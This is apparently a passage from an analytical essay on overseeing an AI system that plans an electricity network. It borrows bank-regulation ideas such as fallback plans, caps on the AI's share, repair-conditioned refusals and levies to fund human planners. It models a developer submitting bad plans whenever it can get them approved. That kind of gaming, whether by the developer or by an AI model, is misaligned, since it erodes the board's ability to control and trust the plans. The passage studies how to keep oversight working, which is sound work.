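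The electricity board could run the network on its fallback plan for one day a year. If refusing costs 50 over a whole year, that day would cost about 0.14. The exercise would keep the human planners in practice and give the board a better estimate of d. But the board might be tempted to choose a mild spring day, which would reveal little about how the plan would work on a cold January evening.

### Limits on debt, size and dependence

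Chari and Kehoe propose limiting how much firms can borrow relative to their value, and taxing firms according to size. A firm with less debt is less likely to go bankrupt, so a government facing a wave of failures has less to gain from a rescue. If the limit is strict enough, the gain is smaller than the damage to the government's reputation, and the government keeps its promise not to rescue firms. But managers who have less reason to fear bankruptcy also have less reason to work hard. Chari and Kehoe therefore want the borrowing limit to be strictest in conditions where bankruptcies would waste the most.

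Limits on size are hard to maintain in a crisis. American law generally stops a bank from buying another if it would then hold more than 10% of the country's deposits, but it exempts purchases of failing banks, so the limit doesn't apply when enforcing it would be most expensive. In May 2023 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank and already above the limit, grew larger by buying First Republic under this exemption.

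An oversight body could limit how much of the network a single AI system plans. This helps only if it reduces the harm of a refusal by more than it reduces the harm of a bad plan. Suppose the system plans a share s of the network, and a bad plan does a harm of 20s. If a refusal does a harm of 50s, the board gives way at every share, so the cap achieves nothing. But if the rest of the network can cover for a small missing part, the harm of a refusal might be 50s². The board then refuses whenever

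50s² < 20s,

or s is below 40%. Farhi and Tirole's argument about splitting banks works in the same way.

A cap is also much easier to introduce early. The region can stop at s = 30% without dismantling anything, but if it waited until s reached 100%, it would first have to rehire planners or find another developer.

### Whether rigid rules bind people to their mistakes

Karnofsky objected that a rigid promise may prevent the right decision later as easily as the wrong one. This objection is strong against a promise to refuse forever, especially if nobody will change their behaviour because of it, but weaker against a refusal that lasts until the proposer fixes the plan.

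A refusal with a fixed end date may be too short to deter a bad plan. Suppose the board suspends a bad plan for a fraction t of the year and then lets it take effect unchanged. In the earlier example, a proposer gained 2 from a bad plan approved for the whole year and 1 from a good one. With the suspension, it still gains 2(1 − t) from the bad plan, so it will submit one unless the suspension lasts more than half the year. If the board instead requires the plan to be repaired before it takes effect, and can tell whether the repair is real, the proposer gains at most 1 − t, so even a short delay makes a bad plan less attractive than a good one.

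The Federal Aviation Administration used this kind of refusal in March 2019. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, it grounded the whole type before anyone had established the cause. The order set no date for the planes' return. The agency lifted it in November 2020, after approving changes to the software and pilot training and specifying the work each aircraft needed. The agency was slower to act than the Chinese and European regulators, but it kept the planes on the ground for twenty months. It probably helped that airlines could fly other aircraft, so d was fairly low.

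Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest similar safeguards for their supervisor, including a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend and a right to a fast appeal. They also warn that rules move discretion into defining and measuring the trigger, as the capital triggers in the 1991 bank law showed.

Another design makes refusal the default. Perez discusses proposals for AI chips that stop working unless a regulator or manufacturer renews their authorisation. But if a hospital relied on those chips, officials would be under strong pressure to renew, and renewal might become a formality.

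### Who would pay for a fallback that is rarely used

The value of a fallback depends on whether the developer responds to it. Suppose a fallback lowers d from 0.5 to 0.1. If the developer submits bad plans whenever it can get them approved, society gains 10 a year with the fallback and loses 20 without it, so the fallback is worth 30 a year. The board never uses it, because the developer then submits no bad plans. If the developer doesn't respond and a fifth of plans are bad by mistake, the fallback is worth 2 a year. If only one plan in a hundred is bad, it is worth 0.1.

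An auditor who finds an unused fallback can't easily tell whether it is deterring bad plans or is unnecessary. Either way, the money spent on it looks wasted, and a finance ministry looking for savings will prefer to conclude that the fallback is unnecessary.

The network companies won't pay enough if they bear only a quarter of the harm from a rejected plan. In the earlier example, planners saved society 8 a year on average but saved the companies only 2, so the companies would not pay a price of 3. A public levy could make up the difference. Britain's electricity market already has a similar scheme, which pays power stations to be available when supplies are short, whether or not they end up running, and recovers the money from electricity suppliers.

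The board could also charge the developer, which profits from the region's dependence. If the charge rose with d, it would discourage the region from relying too heavily on one system, much as Keister's tax discourages short-term debt. The developer would probably pass part of the charge on to customers. After a few quiet years, the developer would also have reason to argue that the fallback was excessive, as the large Swiss banks did about capital for their parent companies.

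A multi-year contract would protect the planners from a single round of budget cuts. It would also need to fund regular practice on the live network, because planners who are only on call may no longer be able to run the network when the board rejects a plan.
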